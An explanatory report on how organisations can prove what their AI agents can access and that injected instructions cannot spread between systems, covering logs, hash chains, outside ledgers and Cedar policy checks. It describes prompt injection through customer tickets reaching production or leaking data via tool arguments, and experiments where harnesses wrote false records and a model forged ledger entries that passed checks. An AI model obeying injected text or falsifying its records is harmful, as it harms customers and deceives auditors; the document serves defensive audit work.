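# Proving what an organisation's AI agents can access, and that injected instructions cannot spread between systems

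## What an organisation would have to prove

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and makes calls to outside software to carry out a task. Organisations give agents credentials for email, databases, code and other agents, and their auditors and customers then want to know which systems an agent can read and change. They also want to know that a malicious instruction hidden in one of those systems cannot travel through the agent and take effect in another. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, asked about both subjects in a single consultation in February, including how to authorise and audit agents and how to control planted instructions.

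### The parts of an agent system

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the internet standards body IETF, describes an agent's work as a loop. A program sends the model the request, descriptions of the available operations and any earlier results. The model returns text that specifies the next call. The program makes that call, adds the result to the model's next input and repeats the process until the task ends. This program is called the harness, and it usually writes the log as well.

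A tool is one operation the agent can call, such as reading a ticket or sending an email. It has a name and arguments, which are the values the model fills in, such as an email's recipient, subject and body. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools run by other software. The software that offers the tools is called an MCP server. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the set of tools may change over time and may depend on the caller's authorization. Any list of what an agent can do therefore needs to include a date and an account name.

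A gateway is a component outside the agent that can allow, deny and record the tool calls passing through it. Under the July revision of the Model Context Protocol standard, calls over HTTP carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can sort them without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The arguments mostly stay inside the message, so a gateway that reads only headers can record that the agent sent an email, but not the recipient.

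A credential proves which agent is calling. A grant is a permission that an authorization server issues, ideally for one exact action, and the agent presents it to the tool as a token. Kasselman and colleagues say the model itself must never have access to credentials, since injected text could cause it to disclose them. They also say that clicking "approve" in the agent's own chat window does not count as authorization until an authorization server has issued a matching grant.

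Prompt injection occurs when an agent obeys text as an instruction that it was only meant to read. An attacker doesn't need direct access to the agent, only a way to write something it will later read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that models receive instructions and data in one stream of text and only predict what comes next. Engineers fixed a similar flaw in database software by separating commands from data. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, and advises designers to assume that an attacker can do whatever the agent's tools can do.

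### A support agent and a coding agent

An imaginary firm runs two agents, with the following access.

| System | Support agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer tickets (untrusted) | reads | none |
| Customer database | reads | none |
| Email | sends | none |
| Issue tracker | writes | reads |
| Production configuration | none | changes |

The support agent answers tickets by email. When a ticket describes a fault, it writes an issue in the tracker. The coding agent picks up the issue and changes the production configuration, the settings under which the live service runs. *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read* (RK, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which one model summarises an untrusted document for a second agent with write access to production. It points out that the document's author gains influence over production that nobody granted. The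 support agent is risky even by itself because it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta".

The firm's access claim is that the two agents can read and change only what the table lists. Its propagation claim is that text in a customer ticket cannot cause a change to production configuration or cause customer records to reach anyone but the customer they concern.

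Taken literally, the propagation claim is false even when the system works as intended. If a customer's fault report leads to an issue and the coding agent then fixes the setting, text in a ticket has caused a change to production. The firm wants to exclude changes that nobody at the firm decided on, so the claim needs a rule about which influence is legitimate.

### Four meanings of access

The support agent may or may not "have access" to production configuration, depending on whether access means what the agent is meant to do, what it is permitted to do, what it can bring about, or what it did.

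Kasselman and colleagues call what an agent is meant to do its mission. Their draft leaves open how a mission, which people usually write in ordinary language, turns into permissions. The permissions can easily diverge from the mission. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a document agent whose task involves a single outside lawyer, but whose tool settings let it email any address.

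*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission, the actions a program may perform on things it reaches directly, from authority, the effects it can cause directly or through others. If Alice has permission to read a password file and sends copies to Bob, who does not, Bob has authority to read the file without permission. Karp gave an example closer to agents in an August mailing-list exchange (Nicol, Karp and Miller, 2026). Someone with permission to call a service that then updates a database has authority to make that update.

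By this standard the support agent has no permission over production configuration, but it may well have authority over it through the coding agent, which plays Alice's role. Miller and Shapiro note that an analysis of permissions alone yields either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Here the answer is "maybe", because a path runs through the tracker. To reach "no", an analyst must know how the programs along that path behave. An analyst can read the code of an ordinary program, but the coding agent is a language model, and it is uncertain how it will behave when it reads hostile text.

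The gap between an agent's settings and what it can actually do is measurable. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as opening a file of stored credentials or erasing files outside the project folder, and reports which of them coding agents could bring about under 13 configurations. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the built-in file editor, but the agent can still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the mode for building software, because it keeps its command line and can edit files from there. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the command line, and the count falls from 552 to 76. An auditor therefore cannot infer what an agent can do from the name "planning mode".

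According to Zhao, a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did. An agent with permission over ten systems may have accessed only two of them in November, but that does not limit which of the ten it can access in December.

### Why a read-only tool can still send data

Access lists usually sort tools into those that read and those that write. In MCP, a server can label a tool read-only, meaning that the tool does not modify its environment. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) stressed that these labels are hints. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so software that connects to an untrusted server must not rely on its labels.

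Even a tool correctly labelled read-only can leak data, because every call sends arguments from the agent to whoever runs the tool. Suppose the firm adds a tool that looks up parcels at a delivery company. The agent sends a tracking number and the company returns a status, without changing any records. But the tracking number field may accept any string of characters, including a customer's home address. If text in a ticket leads the agent to put the address there, the call sends personal data outside the firm.

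The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes the same leak in web browsing, where data can leave inside the address of a page the agent fetches. The agent's visible answer may show no sign of this. *Silent Egress* (2026) examined network traffic instead of the agent's text, and showed that a check of the text can miss sensitive information leaving through tool calls.

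An access list that says only that a tool "reads" is therefore incomplete. The firm must also list who receives the tool's arguments, including the delivery company, since customer data can reach them that way. The MCP specification recommends showing a tool's inputs to the user before each call. That helps when a user is present, but nobody is watching when the support agent works through tickets at night. For a guarantee, the March post points to network controls and sandboxing, which limit where the software can connect regardless of the model's output.

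### Claims that someone else can check

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when its maker has fixed four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, each obtainable and each with a named writer
- the decision rule

An auditor would reject the claim "Our agent is safe" before examining any evidence. The scheme adapts professional assurance, in which a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting a job. Each record's writer must be named, because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could alter it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on how institutions document decisions, relies on Zhao's proof of one consequence: a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing from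 it.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the required records establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if evidence shows that the records captured every such action and that each one conformed. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Supporting the claim is much harder than contradicting it, because a single email that broke the policy is enough to contradict it.

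Zhao gives the example of a firm that claims "a person approves every external email". To make the claim auditable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must have a grant that names the recipient and the exact attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved that grant in advance. For one email, the mail gateway recorded a delivery and the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant, so the email contradicts the claim. For another, the server's log for the hour was lost in a storage migration, so the verdict is undecidable because a grant may have existed. Zhao invented these records for teaching and has not tested the method on a running agent.

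The imaginary firm's two claims might look like this in the same form.

| | Access claim | Propagation claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | A-1, version 2: both agents hold grants for, and call, only the listed systems and operations; arguments go only to listed recipients | F-1, version 1: an engineer approves in advance a grant naming each exact production change; while handling a ticket, the support agent looks up and emails only the customer who opened it |
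| Scope | Every grant in force and every tool call, 1–30 November 2026 | Every production change, database lookup and email by the two agents, 1–30 November 2026 |
| Records and writers | Grant log (authorization server); call log with arguments (gateway) | Grant log (authorization server); change log (configuration system); lookup log (database); delivery log (mail gateway); ticket history (ticket system) |
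| Contradicted if | One grant or call falls outside A-1 | One change has no matching grant in a complete grant log, or one lookup or email concerns another customer |
| Supported if | Both logs are demonstrably complete and every entry conforms | All five logs are demonstrably complete and every entry conforms |
| Undecidable if | Neither condition holds; the auditor names the missing record | Neither condition holds; the auditor names the missing record |

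The worry behind F-1 was customer records reaching the wrong person, but the rule is written in terms of lookups and addresses because an auditor can check those line by line. Zhao lists rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information, among those that records of this kind cannot settle.

The rewritten claims cover less than the originals. A customer who asked what the agents *can* reach now gets an answer about permissions and conduct in one month, which leaves out indirect effects. The propagation claim is weakened more. "Cannot cause" is a claim about what would have happened if the ticket had contained different text, and the November logs record only what happened with the text it did contain. F-1 is also still satisfied if a cleverly worded issue misleads an engineer into approving a harmful change.

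To determine whether a text caused an agent's behaviour, someone has to vary the text and observe the result, or prove something about every possible text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses proof, with computer-checked definitions that compare an agent with a reference version that never obeys untrusted text. Each kind of evidence answers a different question about the firm's two agents.

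| Evidence | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | What could happen under the current settings | Whether the support agent holds a grant for production configuration |
| Logs | What did happen, as far as their writers recorded it | Which production changes the coding agent made in November, and under which grants |
| Attack tests | What happened under the attacks that the testers chose | Whether any of the testers' hostile tickets led to a production change |
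| Theorems | What must hold if the stated assumptions do | That no ticket can lead to an unapproved change, provided every change passes through the check that the proof describes |

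## What logs can prove about the systems an agent touched

Suppose the firm tells a customer that its support agent never wrote to the production configuration in November. A single entry in the configuration system's change log, under a credential that only the support agent uses, would refute the claim. To back up the claim, the firm needs evidence about everything the agent did that month, because a write may have gone unrecorded. Even a complete log shows only what access the agent used, so the customer still wouldn't know whether the agent could have changed the configuration.

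### Two histories that leave the same records

Zhao gives a short proof based on this asymmetry. The model has two kinds of writer. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, may leave an action out of its records but never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter those records. A history is one possible course of events in the period and the records it left. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

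Suppose two histories, H₁ and H₂, leave exactly the same records, but a claim is true in H₁ and false in H₂.

1. The rule reads only the records, which are identical, so it must return the same verdict in both histories.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in H₂.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in H₁.
4. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable".

The firm's policy F-1 requires the support agent, while handling a ticket, to look up only the customer who opened it. In H₁, the agent handles Ana's ticket and looks up only Ana. In H₂, it also looks up Ben, but the harness fails to log the second lookup. An auditor who has only the harness's log sees the same single line about Ana in both cases, so the log cannot prove that the agent followed F-1. This is true however skilled the auditor or honest the firm, as long as H₂ is possible.

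A firm that hands over only the agent's own log cannot prove that the agent took no forbidden action. Suppose that, whatever really happened, the agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record the auditor reads. Then no sound rule can ever return "supported". If the claim is already false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, the same history plus one forbidden action omitted from the agent's log would leave the same records but make the claim false, so the lemma rules out the verdict. Zhao calls the missing ingredient "coverage". Financial auditors get it by tracing outside documents, such as confirmations from third parties, into the company's books. An agent's log has no equivalent outside records unless somebody creates them.

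A gateway's log covers only actions that have to pass through the gateway. If the support agent's process also holds a database password, it could have queried the database directly, and the gateway's log would be the same whether or not it did.

The same reasoning applies to approvals. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient and attachment. If the independent records lack the approval for even one action, or lack one of those arguments, they also fit a history in which nobody approved what the agent did. A click on "approve" reported only by the agent's own chat window cannot show that the policy was followed, because that report is not independent of the agent. An authorization server's record that somebody approved "an email" is also insufficient, because it omits the recipient and attachment.

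Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than proving it. If the records establish that the agent sent an email, and a complete, independent log of grants contains none that covers it, then the email broke the policy, whatever else happened. The log of grants has to be complete because the violation is the absence of a grant. To disprove the simpler claim that the agent never wrote to a system, one recorded write is enough.

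Coverage and approval are necessary, but Zhao does not present them as sufficient. The model also assumes that the audited party never logs an action that did not happen. This hardly matters for F-1, since a firm gains nothing by faking a record of a forbidden lookup. It would matter for a claim that the agent did something, such as checking each customer's identity before answering, because a false log entry could make the claim look true.

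### Five states of evidence about one month's email

Zhao applies the method to the March claim about the document agent. The agent needs an approved grant for each external email with an attachment. Three logs are relevant: the agent's own, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

In the first state, the auditor has only the configuration, which switches on an approval step. The configuration does not record what the agent sent in March, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true.

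Next the auditor receives all three logs for one email, tx-19. The agent's entry lists a grant, a recipient and a hash of the attachment (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes). The authorization server recorded a user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and hash. The gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with a matching hash that it computed itself. The three separately written records agree, and this email met the policy. But the claim covers the whole month, so every other delivery still needs matching records too.

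In the third state, the email has a chat-window confirmation but no grant. This contradicts the claim, but it doesn't show that the user never meant to send the email.

The email from the hour whose server log the firm lost falls into the fourth state, undecidable. The agent's entry records no grant and has no correlation identifier, a shared reference number that would link it to entries elsewhere, so nothing else can replace the missing log. The auditor should report the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

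The last state is the most likely to mislead. The agent's log lists three emails with attachments, and its signatures and hash chain verify, but the gateway's log shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the agent's log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway's log is sound, but it cannot show who sent the email because the firm let a person and an agent share the account. No grant matches the fourth email, but the auditor cannot establish that the agent sent it, so the verdict on it is undecidable.

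### What hash chains and signatures protect

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. Hash chains and signatures are the usual answer. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula, slightly simplified here:

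hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ joins two pieces end to end. If someone edits entry 3, its hash and every later hash no longer match. A signature adds evidence that the holder of a particular key vouched for the entries.

Whoever controls the log can edit entry 3 and recompute every hash from there on, so that the chain still verifies. If they also hold the signing key, they can sign the result. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out in describing a biosecurity screening system for AI agents. To detect either change, an auditor needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source outside the log owner's control. The recorder in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) can publish such values on a public ledger.

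These checks cannot detect an event that was never logged. Suppose the agent reads the records of Ana, Ben and Carla, but the harness logs only Ana and Carla. The log's two entries are still correctly numbered, linked and signed, and they match a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere. Zhao's proof uses the lemma again. Omitting an action changes neither the signed entries nor the outside copy of their hash, so two histories leave the same records and the claim holds in only one. A log can therefore have integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries, without being complete.

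A log can lose entries even when no one acts dishonestly. Shaw tested a service that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy and stores the decision in a hash chain. In one experiment, Shaw set the database to acknowledge entries before saving them to disk, then killed it. Over five runs, the chains lost seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain still passed verification.

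The service normally works in a safer order, saving each decision before it answers and refusing to answer if it cannot save. Shaw tested this over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, with 13 kinds of fault including crashes, network failures and full storage. A client-side checker found no decision that a client had received but that was missing from the chain. Saving first is slower, but on Shaw's laptop one organisation's chain still sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second, far more than a support agent working through tickets is likely to need.

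An auditor cannot assume that a call recorded in such a log actually ran. In Shaw's tests, 287 recorded decisions never reached the client and another 4,548 arrived after the client's two-second deadline, by which time the client would have fallen back on its default. An auditor could also wrongly conclude that a call was blocked, because in the service's observing mode an entry can contain the policy's verdict "deny" for a call that goes ahead anyway. The effective decision is in a separate field. Shaw also assumes that every call goes through the service and that the service's operator is honest. Under Zhao's model, an auditor would need evidence for the first assumption.

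### The records that agent harnesses keep

The harness usually writes the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for coding, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They found that none keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind, and three keep only an append-only log that the framework itself writes, in one case with a checksum that it also computes. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the audit and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. It gave partial credit on the other, and also found no record that qualified.

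Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to one coding harness, aider, and made aider write false records as it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs, and in another 14 it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, omits material from its saved record without such prompting. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, or uses an unaccepted argument, the harness rejects the reply and requests another. The record includes neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, from 19 of the runs, were missing from the records. Rejections account for 35 of the missing calls, and the other two are unexplained.

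SWE-agent never carried out the refused calls, so those gaps hide only attempted actions. They don't matter to an auditor who counts changes to files, but someone investigating whether a hostile ticket had pushed an agent towards the production configuration might lose the best evidence, a call that the harness refused. The gaps also complicate forensic work. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which examines traces left by the agent OpenClaw, treats tool calls that appear in logs but not in the session transcript as a possible sign of tampering. SWE-agent's ordinary behaviour produces a similar mismatch, so investigators would have to rule out that explanation first.

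Dai and colleagues tested whether careful readers could spot a false record. They took 115 records and changed each in one place by removing, rewriting or inventing an item. They refined the changes until a model that saw both versions side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Three models and twenty human annotators then judged the records. Three annotators judged each record, and no reader saw the two versions together.

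| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Humans, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most altered records, but it also called two in five genuine records altered. The models were good at the job people normally give them, correctly naming the fault the agent had been working on from the record in 74% to 91% of runs. They were much worse at judging how good their evidence was. Each model labelled the passages it relied on, and overstated the share corroborated by something beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

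Newer, stronger models may well do better on invented entries. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 outright whether aider's records were faithful, it flagged all 14 that contained the invented sentence, which reported a test run whose output appeared nowhere in the record. It was less reliable on omissions, calling 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. If an honest run could have left the remaining entries, the lemma applies to every reader, and even a better model would find no further evidence of the omission.

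### Checking a log against an outside ledger

A harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings. Dai and colleagues added a separate logger for each. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply. A monitor logged the processes that the harness started and the files that changed. Both wrote to a ledger outside the harness's control.

Scripts then compare the ledger with the harness's record, treating anything missing from the record as an omission and anything that appears only in the record as an invention or a rewrite. The scripts match text and don't rely on a model's judgement, but each record format needs its own short rules and a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

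The most convincing test used rules that the researchers fixed before the records existed. It covered 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or rewritten text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions flagged 15 unaltered records, all from SWE-agent, and the calls it reported were in fact missing from them. The researchers later tested two more harnesses under the same rules and detected 52 of 56 alterations. The check for invented or rewritten text again flagged no unaltered records.

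An earlier test used 115 altered records from five harnesses driven by a DeepSeek model, and the comparison reported 109 of the alterations. Its false-alarm rate is less reliable. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. After the researchers added exemptions for what they had found, it flagged one. Adjusting the rules this way can make a method look better than it is, so the result with fixed rules carries more weight.

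The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to insert false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded because the rule checked only whether a sentence had occurred, not how often. A one-line fix caught all 50 attempts in a second round, although the fixed check also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

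A false record is harder to detect when the harness feeds the model the same falsehood, because the model-side ledger then contains it too. The researchers built a harness that reported failed tests as passed. A second writer that recorded only conversations with the model would have missed all 11 false reports. The monitor caught them all, with no false alarms in 14 control runs, because it had recorded each test process's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure.

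A second record can expose calls missing from an agent's log, but its value depends on where it comes from. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) deleted calls from the records of financial agents and compared what remained with a second record, which the same program made as each tool finished. When it deleted every call, the comparison flagged all 48 runs. A simpler check, which looked only for tools the task required, flagged 24 because optional calls were not on its list. But both records came from one process, so a fault or an attacker in that process could corrupt both.

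*Hearsay*'s ledger avoids that problem, but it was tested only on fourteen coding tasks. Each lasted at most seven minutes and ran on a machine where the researchers could watch every process and file. The support agent's emails, lookups and issues take effect on other systems, so a local monitor might record a request leaving but not what the mail server did with it. Dai and colleagues did not compare agent records with logs from a mail gateway or database, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how well that would work.

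They also assumed that whoever runs the ledger is honest. As a partial test, they retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and they matched the ledger's byte for byte. This comparison would help expose an operator who rewrote the entries for model calls, but it would not expose false entries about files and processes. It is also no help if the provider keeps no copies or is dishonest. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

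### A log for the support agent

The firm can apply the same idea to business software by using the records kept by the systems that receive the agent's calls as a second log. Every entry in the agent's own log needs the agent's name and version, the ticket number, the grant, the time, and whether the call completed, failed or was refused, plus details specific to the operation. The coding agent is included too, because the path from a ticket to production ends with its changes.

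| Operation | Details to record | Second writer |
|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Ticket version, hash of the text | Ticket system |
| Look up a customer | Query, customer numbers, fields returned | Database |
| Send an email | Every recipient, hashes of the body and attachments | Mail gateway |
| Write an issue | Issue number, hash of the text | Issue tracker |
| Change a production setting (coding agent) | Setting, old and new values, issue number | Configuration system |

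Without the ticket number, the logs may be useless. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution whose agents help verify customers' identities. The institution logged the agents' tool calls, but an auditor starting from an applicant's case number could not reliably find the calls behind the decision. The fix was to make every tool require the case number, which meant updating older tools. In the imaginary firm, the support agent should likewise put the ticket number in the issue, so that an auditor can trace a production change back to the customer's text.

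Logs also often omit permission grants and times. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about sequences of actions. The logs rarely included approvals and never timestamps, so the program fell back on flagging risky types of action and wrongly flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Shah and Kathrotia also compared kinds of log on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone caught 16.7% of the faults. It missed, for example, an agent reusing an approval after the harness had restored an earlier state. Adding the origin of each input, the number of times the agent had used an approval, and changes to the agent's memory raised the share caught to 98.3%. The planted faults were the kinds of failure that the fuller records are designed to detect,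 so the gain in practice is likely to be smaller. Still, it is easy to count how often the agent has used each grant, and F-1 depends on grants that cover one exact change.

Reads need more preparation than writes. A write leaves effects, such as a copy of an email in somebody's inbox or a changed setting, from which an auditor may be able to discover a missing log entry. A lookup leaves the customer database unchanged, so if the database does not log the query at the time, no later inspection of the data will reveal it. The firm therefore has to switch on logging of reads before 1 November. Even then, the log shows when the agent received a customer's address, but not every time the agent used it, because the agent may keep the address in its conversation history and use it days later without another lookup.

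At the end of the month, the auditor checks each log against the other. If a lookup appears only in the database's log, the harness may have failed to record it, or a person may have made it through a shared account. An entry that appears only in the agent's log may be made up, or it may record a call that failed before it reached the database. Some calls will appear twice. In Shaw's tests, 65 calls left two records each when the decision service was slow to answer, one from a client that had given up waiting and one from the service. The auditor therefore needs each call to have an identifier that both systems record, in addition to the ticket number.

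If one of these systems cannot produce a usable log, the firm can put a recorder in front of it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) wraps each MCP server in a proxy that records every request and response in files that the agent can read but not change. A separate program compares those files with the agent's own account and scores the match from 0 to 1. This score is too coarse for F-1, because a log that matches on 999 of 1,000 lookups would score well even if the unmatched one broke the policy.

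A complete log is itself a risk, because it may gather customers' personal data in one place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes such logs as high-value targets. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, so that nobody without the key can test guesses against them, and keeping the full text in a separate encrypted or access-controlled store. The auditor then needs access to that store, because a hash cannot show that an email's body contained another customer's address.

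Whether a second writer counts as independent depends on who is checking the logs. The firm's internal auditor can treat a mail gateway run by the IT department as independent because the agent team doesn't control it. But the firm may own all five systems in the table, so by Zhao's argument, a customer who distrusts the firm could not treat the claim as supported by those logs alone, even if they all agree.

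*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that outside services write the records instead. When the support agent looks up a parcel, the delivery company would sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt the contents for the agent's owner, and publish the result in a public append-only log. The receipt would contain the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of what the agent sent and received. The firm could not forge a receipt without the delivery company's key. The hash would not reveal whether the agent had sent a tracking number or a home address, so the firm would also have to produce the original input to be checked against the hash.

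A set of receipts can also be incomplete. Figuera notes that if a log operator returns ten receipts when twenty exist, the ten still pass every check. Querying several independent logs, or downloading and searching a whole log, would help to find the missing receipts. Neither would help if the agent used a service that issues no receipts, or if a service colluded with the people who run the agent. No service had adopted the scheme when Figuera wrote in May 2026.

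## Proving permissions from written policies

A customer who wants to learn what the support agent could have done in November needs the rules that determine which calls are allowed. If the firm writes those rules in a simple enough language, a program can check them against every possible request, whereas a test covers only the requests somebody thought of.

### How Cedar decides a request

Cedar is a language for such rules. Amazon developed it, released it as open source, and uses it in the gateway of AgentCore, its service for running agents. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe the language in *Cedar*, the extended version of a peer-reviewed paper. Most of them worked for Amazon, so the paper is not independent, but researchers elsewhere have since built on the code.

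A Cedar request names who is asking, the action, the resource it affects, and a context with details such as the time. Each policy either permits or forbids the requests that match it. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the decision on a request r is:

allowed(r) = (some permit matches r) ∧ ¬(some forbid matches r)

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. Cedar has no general loops and its policies have no side effects, so every decision terminates, and the same request with the same data always gets the same answer.

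The AgentCore gateway decides whether to allow each tool call that reaches it, and it can check the call's arguments. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, one policy lets an agent apply a bulk discount only for a platinum customer who orders at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model cannot alter. The model fills in the quantity, and the gateway refuses anything below 50. But if the model enters 50 for an order of 10, this policy cannot detect the error.

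### From a policy to a formula

Amazon was already analysing access policies this way before Cedar. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) presents Zelkova, which translates Amazon's cloud access policies into formulas for an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver takes a formula about things like numbers, strings and sets, and looks for values that make it true. It may find such values, show that none exist, or, for some kinds of formula, fail to reach an answer. The approach has spread beyond Amazon. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a checker that the software company Stedi built on Microsoft's Z3 solver to help prove that the company's own accounts can never read customer data.

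To check a policy, an analyst has the solver search for a request that the policy allows but the requirement forbids. If one exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample. If none exists, the requirement holds for every request.

Amazon designed Cedar so that this translation would be exact. Cutler and colleagues prove that the solver finds a difference between two rules exactly when the rules disagree on some well-formed input, so it misses no real differences and raises no false alarms. A cruder translation would raise false alarms, such as reporting that a rule applies when team A belongs to team B and B also belongs to A, which cannot happen in a valid hierarchy. A general formula banning such cycles could leave the solver without an answer, so Cedar's translator bans them only among the entities that the policy refers to. On three example applications, translating and solving a question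 took 75 milliseconds on average.

The translator can be wrong. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that subtle mistakes in the encoding can silently invalidate an analysis and are hard to catch by testing. In 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved their translation correct only on paper. Torlak provides a translator verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The engine that makes the live decisions is a separate program written in Rust. Cedar's developers test it against a Lean model with random inputs, and this testing had exposed nearly two dozen bugs by 2024. They have not proved the Rust code correct.

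### Can the support agent write anywhere else?

The imaginary firm might give its support agent three permissions:

1. It may read tickets and the customer database.
2. It may send email.
3. It may write to any system in the group "support tools".

The firm intends the group to contain only the issue tracker. It now asks whether any request lets the agent write outside the tracker and email:

allowed(agent, action, system) ∧ agent = support ∧ action ∈ {write, send} ∧ system ∉ {issue tracker, email}

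In this constructed example, the solver finds values that make the formula true.

| Part of the counterexample | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent | support agent |
| Action | write |
| System | production configuration |
| Group membership | production configuration belongs to "support tools" |

If the production configuration is not in that group today, a test against the current groups would pass. The solver checks every membership that the policy's schema allows, where the schema is the list of types and relations that rules may refer to. Whoever manages the group could therefore give the agent write access to production without editing the policy.

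The firm changes the third rule to name the issue tracker. The first rule matches only reads, the second only email and the third now only the tracker, so no values satisfy the formula and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". The support agent therefore has no permission to write anywhere else, whatever a ticket contains. It may still have indirect access, because the coding agent reads the issues that the support agent writes.

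### An edit that looks stricter

Next, the firm stops the support agent from sending files. The second rule becomes "it may send email, unless the email has an attachment". A few weeks later, someone adds a condition: "unless the email has an attachment and more than one recipient". The rule is longer and looks stricter.

| Email | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No attachment | allowed | allowed |
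| Attachment, one recipient | refused | allowed |
| Attachment, several recipients | refused | refused |

The added condition narrows the exception, so the permission covers more emails. If the firm asks the solver for an email that the new policy allows and the old one blocks, the solver returns an email with an attachment and a single recipient.

AWS gives an example of the same mistake. A policy refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an edit restricts that refusal to orders above 200 units. The gateway used to refuse the discount on an order for 73 units, but now allows it. The analysis tool labels the new policy "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced an open-source release of these tools, so a customer with a copy of the firm's policy can repeat the check without relying on the firm's report.

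### What has to be true outside the policy

The solver's result is about a text. Whether it also holds for the running agent depends on facts that the solver cannot check.

| Condition | How it could fail at the firm | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Every call passes through the gateway | The agent's process can connect to the database directly | Network rules under which each system accepts connections only from the gateway |
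| The analysed policy is the one in force | Someone attaches a new version on 12 November | A hash of the active policy, logged with each decision |
| The agent has no other credential | A database password remains in the agent's settings | A list of active credentials from each system |
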